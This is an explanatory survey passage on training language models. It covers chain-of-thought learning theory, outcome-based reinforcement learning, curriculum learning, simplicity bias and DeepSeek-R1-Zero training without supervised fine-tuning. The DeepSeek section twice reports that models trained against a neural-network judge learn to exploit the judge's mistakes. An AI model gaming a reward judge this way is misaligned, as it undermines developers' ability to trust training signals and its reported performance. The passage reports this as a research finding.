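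One of their constructions shows where the gap comes from. Each rule has its own secret, infinite string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the secret, the rule writes the secret's next bit, and otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the secret starts with 1,000 zeros and continues with random bits, every prompt is a string of 1 to 1,000 zeros, and T is 1,000. The answer to a prompt of k zeros is then bit k + 1,000 of the secret.

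An end-to-end learner gets one useful bit from each new prompt. If it guesses the answers it has not seen, it needs about 2,300 random examples to reach a 5 per cent error rate. But the chain for a prompt of k zeros contains the next 1,000 bits of the secret, which include the answers to all shorter prompts. A learner that sees whole chains reaches the same error rate with about nine of them.

Growth in proportion to T is the worst case. Hanneke and colleagues also construct sets of rules for which the number of examples an end-to-end learner needs grows at almost any slower rate. If there are only N possible rules, Joshi and colleagues show that an end-to-end learner needs at most (2/ε)(log N + log(1/δ)) examples, however long the chain. This bound applies to any network with a fixed number of weights stored at a fixed precision, but N is enormous for real networks. With a billion 16-bit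 weights, log N is about 11 billion.

A learner also needs to be able to find a rule that fits its examples. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. A chain-of-thought learner can find suitable weights efficiently by linear programming, but under common cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn these rules from answers alone.

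Two later papers extend the comparison. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies learners that predict one case after another and counts their mistakes. If the learners see only the final token, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow with the length of the chain. Seeing the full chain removes that growth for a broad family of rules. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) allows the rule to choose tokens at random, as language models usually do.

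In their setting, a chain-of-thought learner never needs more examples than an end-to-end learner, because it can ignore everything but the answers. They also prove that an end-to-end learner needs at most on the order of T/ε times as many examples as a chain-of-thought learner that meets a somewhat stricter standard of accuracy. With unlimited computing time, training on whole chains can therefore save examples but is never necessary.

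The saving is well below that limit for one fairly natural set of rules, in which a weighted sum of the last d tokens sets the probability of the next one. Doron-Arad and colleagues find that, with chains of d² tokens, the chain-of-thought learner needs about d/ε examples and the end-to-end learner about d²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. If d is 100, the chains are 10,000 tokens long but reduce the number of examples only about a hundredfold. Computing time is again the bigger obstacle, because no efficient algorithm can learn these rules end to end if parity with noisy labels is as hard to learn as cryptographers believe.

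Learning the individual steps can also be a waste of effort. In another construction by Joshi and colleagues, D special strings each have a secret bit. The rule writes the secret bit after a special string and 0 after anything else. To predict a single step well, a learner may need at least D/2 examples. But after two steps the answer is always 0, because a special string with one more bit on the end is no longer special, so a learner that only has to predict the answer needs no examples. Similarly, a child can tell whether the product of two long numbers is even without knowing long multiplication.

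In this construction, end-to-end learning is easier than learning the single step, but not easier than learning from chains, since a learner with the chains can ignore all but the last token.

### Finding the steps by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model can find the intermediate steps itself when it is rewarded only for the right answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves the conditions under which this works for one small task.

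The task has 2n numbered points in two separate chains of n, with an arrow from each point to the next. The model receives all the arrows in jumbled order, then a starting point, and has to name the last point in the starting point's chain. For example, if n = 4 and the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 2→8→6→4, the answer for starting point 7 is 5. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is the right one and 0 if it is not, so guessing between the two ends gives an average reward of 1/2.

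Their first theorem shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot always answer in one step. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. Such a transformer can compute only functions in the complexity class TC⁰. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a transformer that solved the two-chain task in one step could also compute the result of a long series of shuffles of five objects. That problem is in TC⁰ only if TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that includes everything in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

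The theorem says that for any fixed number of layers, there is a chain length at which the transformer fails. A deeper transformer may handle that length and fail on a longer one. Writing down a fixed number of intermediate points does not help on long enough chains either. But a transformer with a single layer can solve the task almost perfectly at any length if it writes down every intermediate point. The steps are necessary when the model answers, but this does not mean that training has to demonstrate them.

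Whether reinforcement learning finds the steps depends on how many training examples are easy. An example is easy if its starting point is close to the end of its chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues write Q(i) for the probability that an example starts at the i-th point, and define the s-simplicity mass as

$$\sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1} Q(i)$$

The s-simplicity mass is the share of examples that the model can solve in at most s forward steps. If half of the examples start one or two steps from the end, the 2-simplicity mass is 0.5.

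The second theorem says that reinforcement learning succeeds if a share c of the examples is within some fixed distance s of the end. After a training time of order

$$t = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

each step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, even from starting points further back than any in training. The reward does not penalise detours, and a model that wandered back and forth along the right chain could score just as well, but training still leads to the direct route. The proof also requires that no examples have intermediate difficulty, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues think is an artefact of their method.

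In the third theorem there are no easy examples. Every starting point is more than some fixed fraction a of the chain's length from the end, so the distance grows with n. Then, for any

$$t < \varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$$

the probabilities of the model's responses differ from those before training by less than ε in total. Here κ is a positive number that does not depend on n. In other words, the model hardly changes until the training time is exponential in the length of the chain.

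A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an untrained model steps forward 80 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts two steps from the goal, it avoids jumping 64 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.82. If training reduces the chance of a jump at each step from 20 to 19 per cent, the reward rises to 0.828. If it starts 50 steps away, the same improvement raises the reward from 0.500007 to 0.500013. The reward rises about 1,300 times as much in the short example, so the gradient is far larger, although both examples require the same skill.

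The theorems apply to a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Training adjusts only some of its weights and uses exact average gradients instead of estimates from samples. The theorem about success also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for following the arrows forwards, which stands in for what a real model learns in pretraining.

Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications in small experiments. They trained all the weights from small random values, using sampled responses. With chains of 12 points, a model trained only on starting points at most four steps from the end solved every test example that started up to 11 steps from the end.

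They then tried a harder task with real language models. Each problem gave equations that defined variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter model, which had ordinary pretraining. The other had the same kind of architecture but was pretrained only on worked solutions to easier problems of this type. "Complexity" in the table measures how much reasoning a problem requires.

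| Problems in RL training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at complexity 15 | Model pretrained on worked solutions, tested at complexity 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test complexity | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| Every complexity up to that of the test | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| Only easier problems | 91.6% (complexity 1 to 10) | 78.68% (complexity 1 to 17) |

Training on the same kind of problem as the test was the worst of the three choices. The Qwen model did much better on the hardest problems after training that included none of them than after training on those problems. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because progress on the hard problems had levelled off. Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran a comparison that kept the number of different complexities, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget the same. Including easy problems still helped substantially, so variety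 alone does not explain the result, but very easy problems by themselves were not enough.

Ran-Milo and colleagues describe training on only hard problems as a complete failure to generalise, which seems too strong for a model that solves about half of them. At complexity 15 the model evidently received many rewards, unlike the model in the theorem, whose responses are barely better than chance. The experiment supports the advice to include easy problems but does not reproduce the exponential barrier.

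### From the theorems to real training

Many of these theorems prove only that some set of rules is hard to learn from answers alone. Their proofs may use rules designed to be hard, like the ones with the secret string, and nobody knows how closely the reasoning in a law exam or a debugging session resembles them. In some of the comparisons by Doron-Arad and colleagues, the set of rules changes with the accuracy required of the learner. Parity is a more natural task, but few practical questions have answers that flip whenever any one of 20 facts changes. If a partly right method gives better answers than a wrong one, gradient descent can use that difference to improve.

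A lack of easy examples is also easier to fix than the third theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues suggests. In the two-chain task, a programmer can turn any hard example into an easy one by moving the starting point to just before the end of its chain. The programmer doesn't have to solve the hard example first, because the arrow into the last point identifies the new starting point. The theorem rules out learning by one method from a fixed supply of hard examples, but it doesn't cover cases where a developer can edit them.

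*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses learners that make their own easier problems. The learner must track a state through T updates, as a bank tracks a balance through a series of transactions. Any stretch of a long problem is itself a complete short problem, so the learner can practise on short stretches and then join them together. If it can ask for the correct state at any point it chooses, the number of states it has to ask for grows more slowly than any power of T, whereas labelling every step would take at least T labels.

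Rajaraman and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning, where the learner starts from a weak model and can only check whether a final state is right. Suppose the weak model gets each update right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete 100 updates without a mistake only about once in 38,000 attempts, which rarely gives it anything to learn from, but it will complete ten updates about a third of the time. Their method requires success only on short stretches, then builds up to longer ones. It works because the current state contains everything that matters about the past. A proof or a long program is harder to divide this way, since a late step may depend on any earlier one. Their analysis also leaves out randomness in the model's choice of tokens.

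Real training data contain easy cases that nobody planned. The web has one-step sums as well as twenty-step ones, and textbooks print worked solutions beside the exercises. The theorem concerns only whether the data include easy examples, not whether putting them first helps. To test the theorem's negative half on a real language model, a developer would have to remove the easy problems from trillions of tokens of text, along with any worked solutions that break hard problems into easy steps.

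## Do networks have to learn simple things first?

Children learn to add before they learn algebra, and many people expect networks to need a similar order. They may mean that a network has to train on easy examples before hard ones, or that it always learns simple skills before complex ones, whatever order the examples come in. A "stage" can therefore be a period of easy training or a simple skill, and a network might skip the easy training but still have to learn the simple skill first.

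### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, described a recurrent network that learned grammar only when it started small. The network had 70 hidden units and was trained to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language resembling English. Nouns and verbs had to agree in number, and sentences could contain relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", the network had to retain the plural "boys" across the relative clause.

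The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It sometimes got the main verb right but missed the agreement between a noun and the verb next to it. He then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first had only simple sentences, the second had a quarter complex ones, and so on until every sentence was complex. The network then learned the grammar and handled new sentences. It also succeeded on the full language when Elman limited its memory early in training. He erased its running summary after every three or four words at first, then lengthened the interval.

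Elman's explanation was that the full language mixes several regularities, such as number, word class and which verbs take an object, and spreads them over long distances. In simple sentences, most of these regularities appear close together. Once the network can tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural, gradient descent has far fewer solutions left to search. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might likewise be a prerequisite for learning a language.

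Elman pointed out that starting small can also prevent a network from learning a function. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If a teacher withholds the case where both are 1 until late in training, the network typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot change its weights to fit the fourth.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat the grammar result with almost the same network. They trained some networks on a mix with 75 per cent complex sentences throughout, and others first on mixes with 0, 25 and 50 per cent, then on the same final mix. Both groups had the same amount of training, 26 passes over 10,000 sentences. Across six versions of the language, with 20 networks in each condition, starting with simpler mixes never gave the better result. The networks trained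 on the 75 per cent mix throughout were nearly perfect on sentences with up to one relative clause and did quite well with two.

Rohde and Plaut's training settings differed from Elman's. They drew their starting weights from between −1 and 1, while Elman drew his from between −0.001 and 0.001. With weights as small as Elman's, every hidden unit outputs almost exactly 0.5 whatever the input, so at first the network's memory holds almost nothing about earlier words. Rohde and Plaut also used a learning rate of 0.004 instead of Elman's 0.1, a different measure of error, and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next.

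To test whether settings explained the disagreement, Rohde and Plaut retrained their networks with settings like Elman's. The squared error was 0.088 for networks that began with the full language and 0.107 for those that started small, compared with 0.0042 under Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Better settings thus cut the error about twentyfold, while starting small raised it by about a fifth, contrary to Elman's result. Poor settings probably explain why Elman's network failed on the full language, but they do not explain why it succeeded when it started small. Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce that success, although Elman had repeated both of his results with various designs and settings.

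The languages differed too. In most of Rohde and Plaut's versions, meaning restricted which words could go together. For example, only dogs could bark. A clause such as "who bark" then gives a clue to the noun before it, and the network can build up from short-range connections to long-range ones on its own. The more clauses followed such restrictions, the more starting with the full language helped. Starting small did help with one language, lowering the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Every sentence in that language was complex, and the clauses did not depend on the nouns they described. Rohde and Plaut (1999) concluded in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* that the networks needed neither simplified sentences nor limited memory.

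### A task that seemed to need a hint

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) designed a task that seemed to make a stronger case for a teacher. Each image contains three small shapes, which may be rotated or doubled in size, and the network has to decide whether all three are the same. A network first trained with extra labels to identify the shapes in each image could then do the task after a few tens of thousands of examples. Without those labels, every method they tried, including decision trees and networks with unsupervised pretraining, did no better than chance. Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that the task was difficult because it combined two hard steps, recognising the shapes and comparing them.

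Five years later, Ramapuram and Webb solved the task without the hint in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018). They used a network with 98.5 per cent fewer weights and four general-purpose improvements: batch normalization, the Adam optimizer, a newer activation function and better-scaled starting weights. With 80,000 training images, its error was 1 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the best earlier network that had the hint. They also rebuilt the original network and found that it made progress without the hint if they trained it for more than 1,000 passes through the data. The obstacle that Gülçehre and Bengio found came from the training methods of 2013 and the length of their runs.

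Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder. In one version, an image contains eight symbols of four possible kinds, and the network has to decide whether they can all be paired off. Standard image networks did poorly. ResNet-34, a widely used design, averaged 79 per cent after training on as many as 100 million images. Providing an intermediate result again helped. A simple network solved the task easily when Ramapuram and Webb gave it the number of symbols of each kind.

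The researchers' own network, TypeNet, reached 100 per cent without the counts. It compares each part of the image with a set of learned templates and adds up the matches over the whole image, which makes counting easy. They designed it by studying the task, so its structure provides some of the help that a teacher might have put into the labels. No network they tried, including TypeNet, fully solved the version with fourteen symbols of seven kinds.

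### Easy-to-hard training in larger experiments

These disputes concern single tasks, some of which their designers chose for being awkward. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested the idea more broadly by training over 25,000 networks to classify images. They ranked the images from easy to hard by how reliably other networks classified each one without having trained on it. Training runs started with the easy images, the hard ones or a random selection, and added the rest on one of 180 schedules.

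The best of 180 schedules will usually beat an ordinary run by luck alone. To account for this, Wu and colleagues trained 540 ordinary networks, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the best group average with the best average from the schedules. In this comparison, no ordering gave a significant improvement. Easy-first training, but not hard-first training, did help when some of the labels were wrong, or when training was very short, at one or five passes through the images instead of a hundred.

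The result for short training suggested that curricula might help language models, which may be trained on most of their text only once or a few times. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared five ways of ordering pretraining text, using six measures of difficulty, and found that an easy-to-hard order can make training more efficient when used as a warm-up. Such a warm-up can save compute, but the result does not imply that training fails without it.

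*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three curricula that rank text by linguistic features, in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. It also compares random order with one of the curricula at 1 billion parameters. The curricula made training more stable, but mainly in the smaller models. One explanation is that a small model runs short of capacity late in training, so the examples it trains on at that point matter more. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and if the trend continues, the order of easy and hard text should affect them even less.

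### Practising the parts separately

A teacher can also teach the skills separately, as schools do when they drill multiplication before setting word problems about shopping. Huang, He and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Laying the Foundation First?* with two open 7-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The complex task was a set of school mathematics word problems and a harder version with longer numbers. The basic skill was arithmetic, which they taught with generated exercises that spelled out each calculation. For example, the model would split 12 × 43.5 into 12 × 40, 12 × 3 and 12 × 0.5.

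The practice worked, in that LLaMA-2's accuracy on the more difficult multiplications rose from 23 to 93 per cent. Its score on the harder word problems hardly moved, though, because it went on writing down products in one go, as it had before the practice. Huang and colleagues then trained the models on word problems whose solutions spelled out the arithmetic in the same way as the exercises. These are the percentages of word problems that the models got right:

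| Training | LLaMA-2, original problems | LLaMA-2, harder problems | Mistral, original problems | Mistral, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word problems | 38.67 | 13.60 | 55.72 | 20.41 |
| Arithmetic practice, with some word problems mixed in | 35.78 | 13.76 | 55.72 | 22.45 |
| Word problems with the arithmetic spelled out | 41.77 | 24.66 | 56.63 | 32.65 |
| Arithmetic practice, then word problems with the arithmetic spelled out | 48.36 | 28.06 | 57.92 | 36.56 |

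On the harder problems, both models made about three quarters of the total gain without the practice stage, which Huang and colleagues call indispensable. More of the same word problems probably would not have produced the rest of the gain, since LLaMA-2's accuracy levelled off when it trained on those alone. A larger and more varied set might have done better.

LLaMA-2 also learned the basic skill from the complex task, the reverse of the order a school would expect. Training on word problems with the arithmetic spelled out raised its accuracy on the difficult multiplications from 23 to 41 per cent, without separate arithmetic practice. It did not learn the skill from scratch, however, because both models' pretraining had included plenty of arithmetic.

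### Why simple patterns usually come first

Even when nobody orders the material, networks tend to fit simple patterns before complex ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and a very small model shows one source of it. Suppose the model predicts a number by adding up several independent patterns in its input, each multiplied by a weight. Let λᵢ be the average squared size of pattern i, which is large if the pattern is common or strong. If the loss is half the average squared error, then after k updates of gradient descent the remaining error in weight i is

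$$w_i^{*} - w_i^{(k)} = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^k \,\big(w_i^{*} - w_i^{(0)}\big)$$

where wᵢ* is the best value of the weight and η is the learning rate. With η at 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 is 90 per cent learned after 22 updates. A pattern with λ = 0.01 takes about 2,300. The model will learn the common pattern first in every run, yet the rare one does not depend on it at all. If a developer removed the common pattern from the data, the rare one would still take 2,300 updates.

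Depth can also make complicated patterns slower to learn. In a network with many layers, a complicated pattern may affect the output only through several weights multiplied together. If there are four such weights and each starts at 0.1, the gradient for any one of them contains the product of the other three, which is 0.001, so progress is very slow at first. As the weights grow, so do the gradients, and the network may then learn the pattern quite suddenly.

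In other cases the complex skill builds on the simple one, as when a network learns a long parity from intermediate labels. The simple pattern comes first in both kinds of case, so an experimenter has to interfere with the order to tell them apart.

### Blocking an early skill

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Like other transformers, BERT has many attention heads, which each determine how much a word draws on every other word in the text. During training, some heads come to specialise in words that are directly linked by grammar. When BERT fills in "nests" in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may draw mostly on "ugly" and another on "builds".

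The loss falls steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates, and this pattern appears abruptly early in that period. Soon afterwards, the model's score jumps on a grammar test that requires it to give a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. The order was the same in all three runs, which suggested that the attention pattern was a stage on the way to grammar. But runs with a stronger pattern did not produce better models, which cast doubt on that explanation.

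To test whether the model needed the pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in words, D(xᵢ) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word xᵢ, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. The coefficient λ has nothing to do with the λᵢ above. When it is positive, training penalises attention between grammatical neighbours, and when it is negative, training rewards it. These were the results after 100,000 updates, averaged over three runs:

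| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Brief suppression of the pattern lowered the loss slightly, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Once Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. They think the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which the model can learn better while the pattern is suppressed.

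When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, the model never showed a clear jump in grammar and ended up worse on every measure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems a little strong, because the suppressed model still scored 0.67 on the grammar test, where guessing would score 0.50. They themselves note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same abilities. Permanent suppression also stops the finished model from using the pattern, so it is unclear from the lower score whether the model needs the pattern to learn grammar or to apply it after training.

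Suppressing the pattern for a limited time and then releasing it is a better test of the stage. At around 6,000 updates, the suppressed model suddenly improved using the competing strategy. If the penalty lasted beyond that point, the usual spike in grammatical attention never came, even after the penalty was removed. The model remained worse than an ordinary one, most of all when the penalty ended midway through the sudden improvement and less so when it ended later. The timing of this skill evidently matters, but all these figures come from runs of fixed length, and further training might make up for the missed pattern.

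Rewarding the pattern from the start produced early gains but then the highest loss of all, with no improvement in grammar. Part of the harm may have come from keeping the reward on throughout, which would have tied up attention heads that the model could have used for something else. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning a simple skill better always helps with what comes later. Chen and colleagues suspect that easy-to-hard curricula have the same weakness, since simple data may encourage a simplistic strategy that is then hard to replace.

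Wu and colleagues also found a regular order in image classification. They recorded when networks learned each image, using 142 combinations of network design and training method, and the order was much the same among networks of similar design. When networks were trained on the hard images first, they learned many of the harder images earlier. With full-length training, they also classified new images about as well as networks that had learned in the usual order. Classifying one image is a small skill, though, and recognising an awkward photograph of a truck may never have depended on recognising a clear one. Grammatical attention is a better candidate for a stage, because blocking it for too long did lasting damage. But the image results show that networks can learn in a regular order without needing that order to perform well.

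## Can a language model skip supervised fine-tuning or mid-training?

Until 2025, developers normally put a base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL), so that it would answer questions rather than continue them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published results for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that became very good at mathematics without SFT.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

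DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model tried.

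DeepSeek put each question into a short template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, each between its own pair of tags. A program checked mathematical answers against known ones and ran computer code on test cases. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. It did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided scoring responses with a neural network, because a model in a long training run learns to exploit that network's mistakes.

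DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in a version that scales each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With 16 responses to each question, the advantage of response i was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where the r's are the rewards. Suppose two of the sixteen answers are right, and count 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so each right response has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If fifteen are right, a right response has an advantage of only 0.26. A rare success therefore has a much larger effect on the weights than a routine one.

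Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of the response under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term slightly penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

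Each step used 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 steps involved about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The model's score in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give the final single-attempt score as 71.0 per cent, the figure DeepSeek first published. During training, the responses grew much longer and the model went back to check its work more often.

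R1-Zero was an awkward product, however. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base model, and this time used SFT twice. The scores after each step show what SFT contributed:

| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | R1 after a small SFT step | After RL | After a broader SFT step | After more RL (finished R1) |
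|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

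R1-Zero nearly matched the finished R1 on AIME and beat it on the Chinese olympiad and the science test, so a model can reach this level in those subjects without SFT. It was far behind R1 in following instructions and in chat, but DeepSeek never rewarded it for either, so its low scores do not show that SFT is the only way to teach them. A program can check whether a model followed some instructions, such as how many paragraphs to write, and AMD used rewards based on such checks in the RL step for Instella-MoE.

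*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the same work, calls the reason for the small SFT step "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning in the first person and in one language. DeepSeek had a stronger reason for the broader SFT step. No program can reliably score an essay, and with a neural network as the judge, RL could run for only a few hundred steps before the model began to exploit the judge. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples and considered SFT indispensable.

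The examples for the small SFT step came from R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT. This reverses the usual order, in which reinforcement learning builds on SFT. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable responses, asked people to rewrite some in a more conversational style, and used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite more in the same way.

### What the base model already contained

R1-Zero skipped SFT, but it may have gained some of SFT's effects indirectly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chat models with SFT, so DeepSeek's base model learned from some text shaped by SFT.

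DeepSeek tested how much this mattered by applying the same kind of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models. Its training data therefore could not include o1's output, though it could include answers from earlier chat models, which were already common on the web. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

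AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek trained its base model, so the training data may also have included the test questions. This probably explains little of the score, because the finished R1 solved about 75 per cent of the questions on AIME 2025, which took place after its training, compared with 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models that had not been through RL, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 competition problems. Given a suitable template, every model could solve some of the problems within eight attempts. DeepSeek-V3-Base also already went back over its work, writing things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". Many readers of DeepSeek's results had thought RL created this behavior. R1-Zero did it more often, but its responses were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

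Liu and colleagues also found a more mundane explanation for some of the growth in response length. The usual form of GRPO averages each response's contribution over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This encourages the model to write at length when it is wrong. When they removed this effect, wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer, and the model reasoned just as well.

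The Qwen2.5 models, which most groups used when they tried to reproduce R1-Zero, are a worse test of skipping SFT than DeepSeek's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0 per cent with DeepSeek's template. A pure base model should need a template to answer questions. Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the pretraining data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made the base model "SFT-like". An experimenter who starts with the wrong template can also credit RL with a large gain when much of it only restores what the model could already do with a different prompt.

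In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a set of 500 problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability that the training brought out.

The Allen Institute for AI could run a cleaner test with Olmo 3 because it had published all of the model's training data. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, it applied RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, using problems checked for overlap with the earlier training data and the tests. Correct rewards improved the model and random rewards did not, which suggests that the gains did not come from leaked answers. But Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions and reasoning traces, so this was not a clean test of skipping supervised fine-tuning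 either.

### Ten more base models

If R1-Zero's success had depended on some peculiarity of DeepSeek's base model, it should have been hard to repeat. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied RL without SFT to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They used the same training settings for all of them and sets of about 8,000 school and competition problems, matched roughly to each model's ability. The only reward was for a right answer. All ten models improved, including these seven:

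| Base model | Average on mathematics tests, before and after RL (%) | AIME 2024, before and after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 4.5 → 27.2 |

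The AIME figures may explain an early failure at DeepSeek. Before R1-Zero, its researchers tried RL on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and found no meaningful improvement. They succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters and more, and concluded that the base model has to be large. But their main benchmark was AIME, and a small model can improve a lot with little change in its AIME score, as DeepSeek-Math 7B did when it more than doubled its average in the table. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B improved on AIME too. What a model learned in pretraining seems to matter at least as much.

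RL also changed how some models solved problems. Mistral Small 24B hardly ever checked its answer or backtracked before RL, but did so in about half of its responses afterwards. The RL-trained model also solved more problems than the base model when both had 128 attempts at each, so RL did more than increase how often the model gave correct answers that the base model already reached occasionally.

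Zeng and colleagues then tested the traditional order by giving Mistral Small 24B either 100 or 500 steps of SFT on about 15,000 short worked solutions before the same RL. The models with SFT started ahead of the one without it but finished behind, and 500 steps did more harm than 100. The models with SFT also checked their answers less often.

How strongly this supports skipping SFT depends on the kind of example used. Short, tidy solutions contain no false starts, so a model that imitates them learns not to look for its own mistakes. DeepSeek's small SFT step used long chains of thought that included checking. After that step, R1 scored almost 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but after the remaining steps it scored slightly higher. SFT on short solutions can limit later reasoning, but the R1 results give no reason to think that SFT on long ones must.

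### When no attempt succeeds

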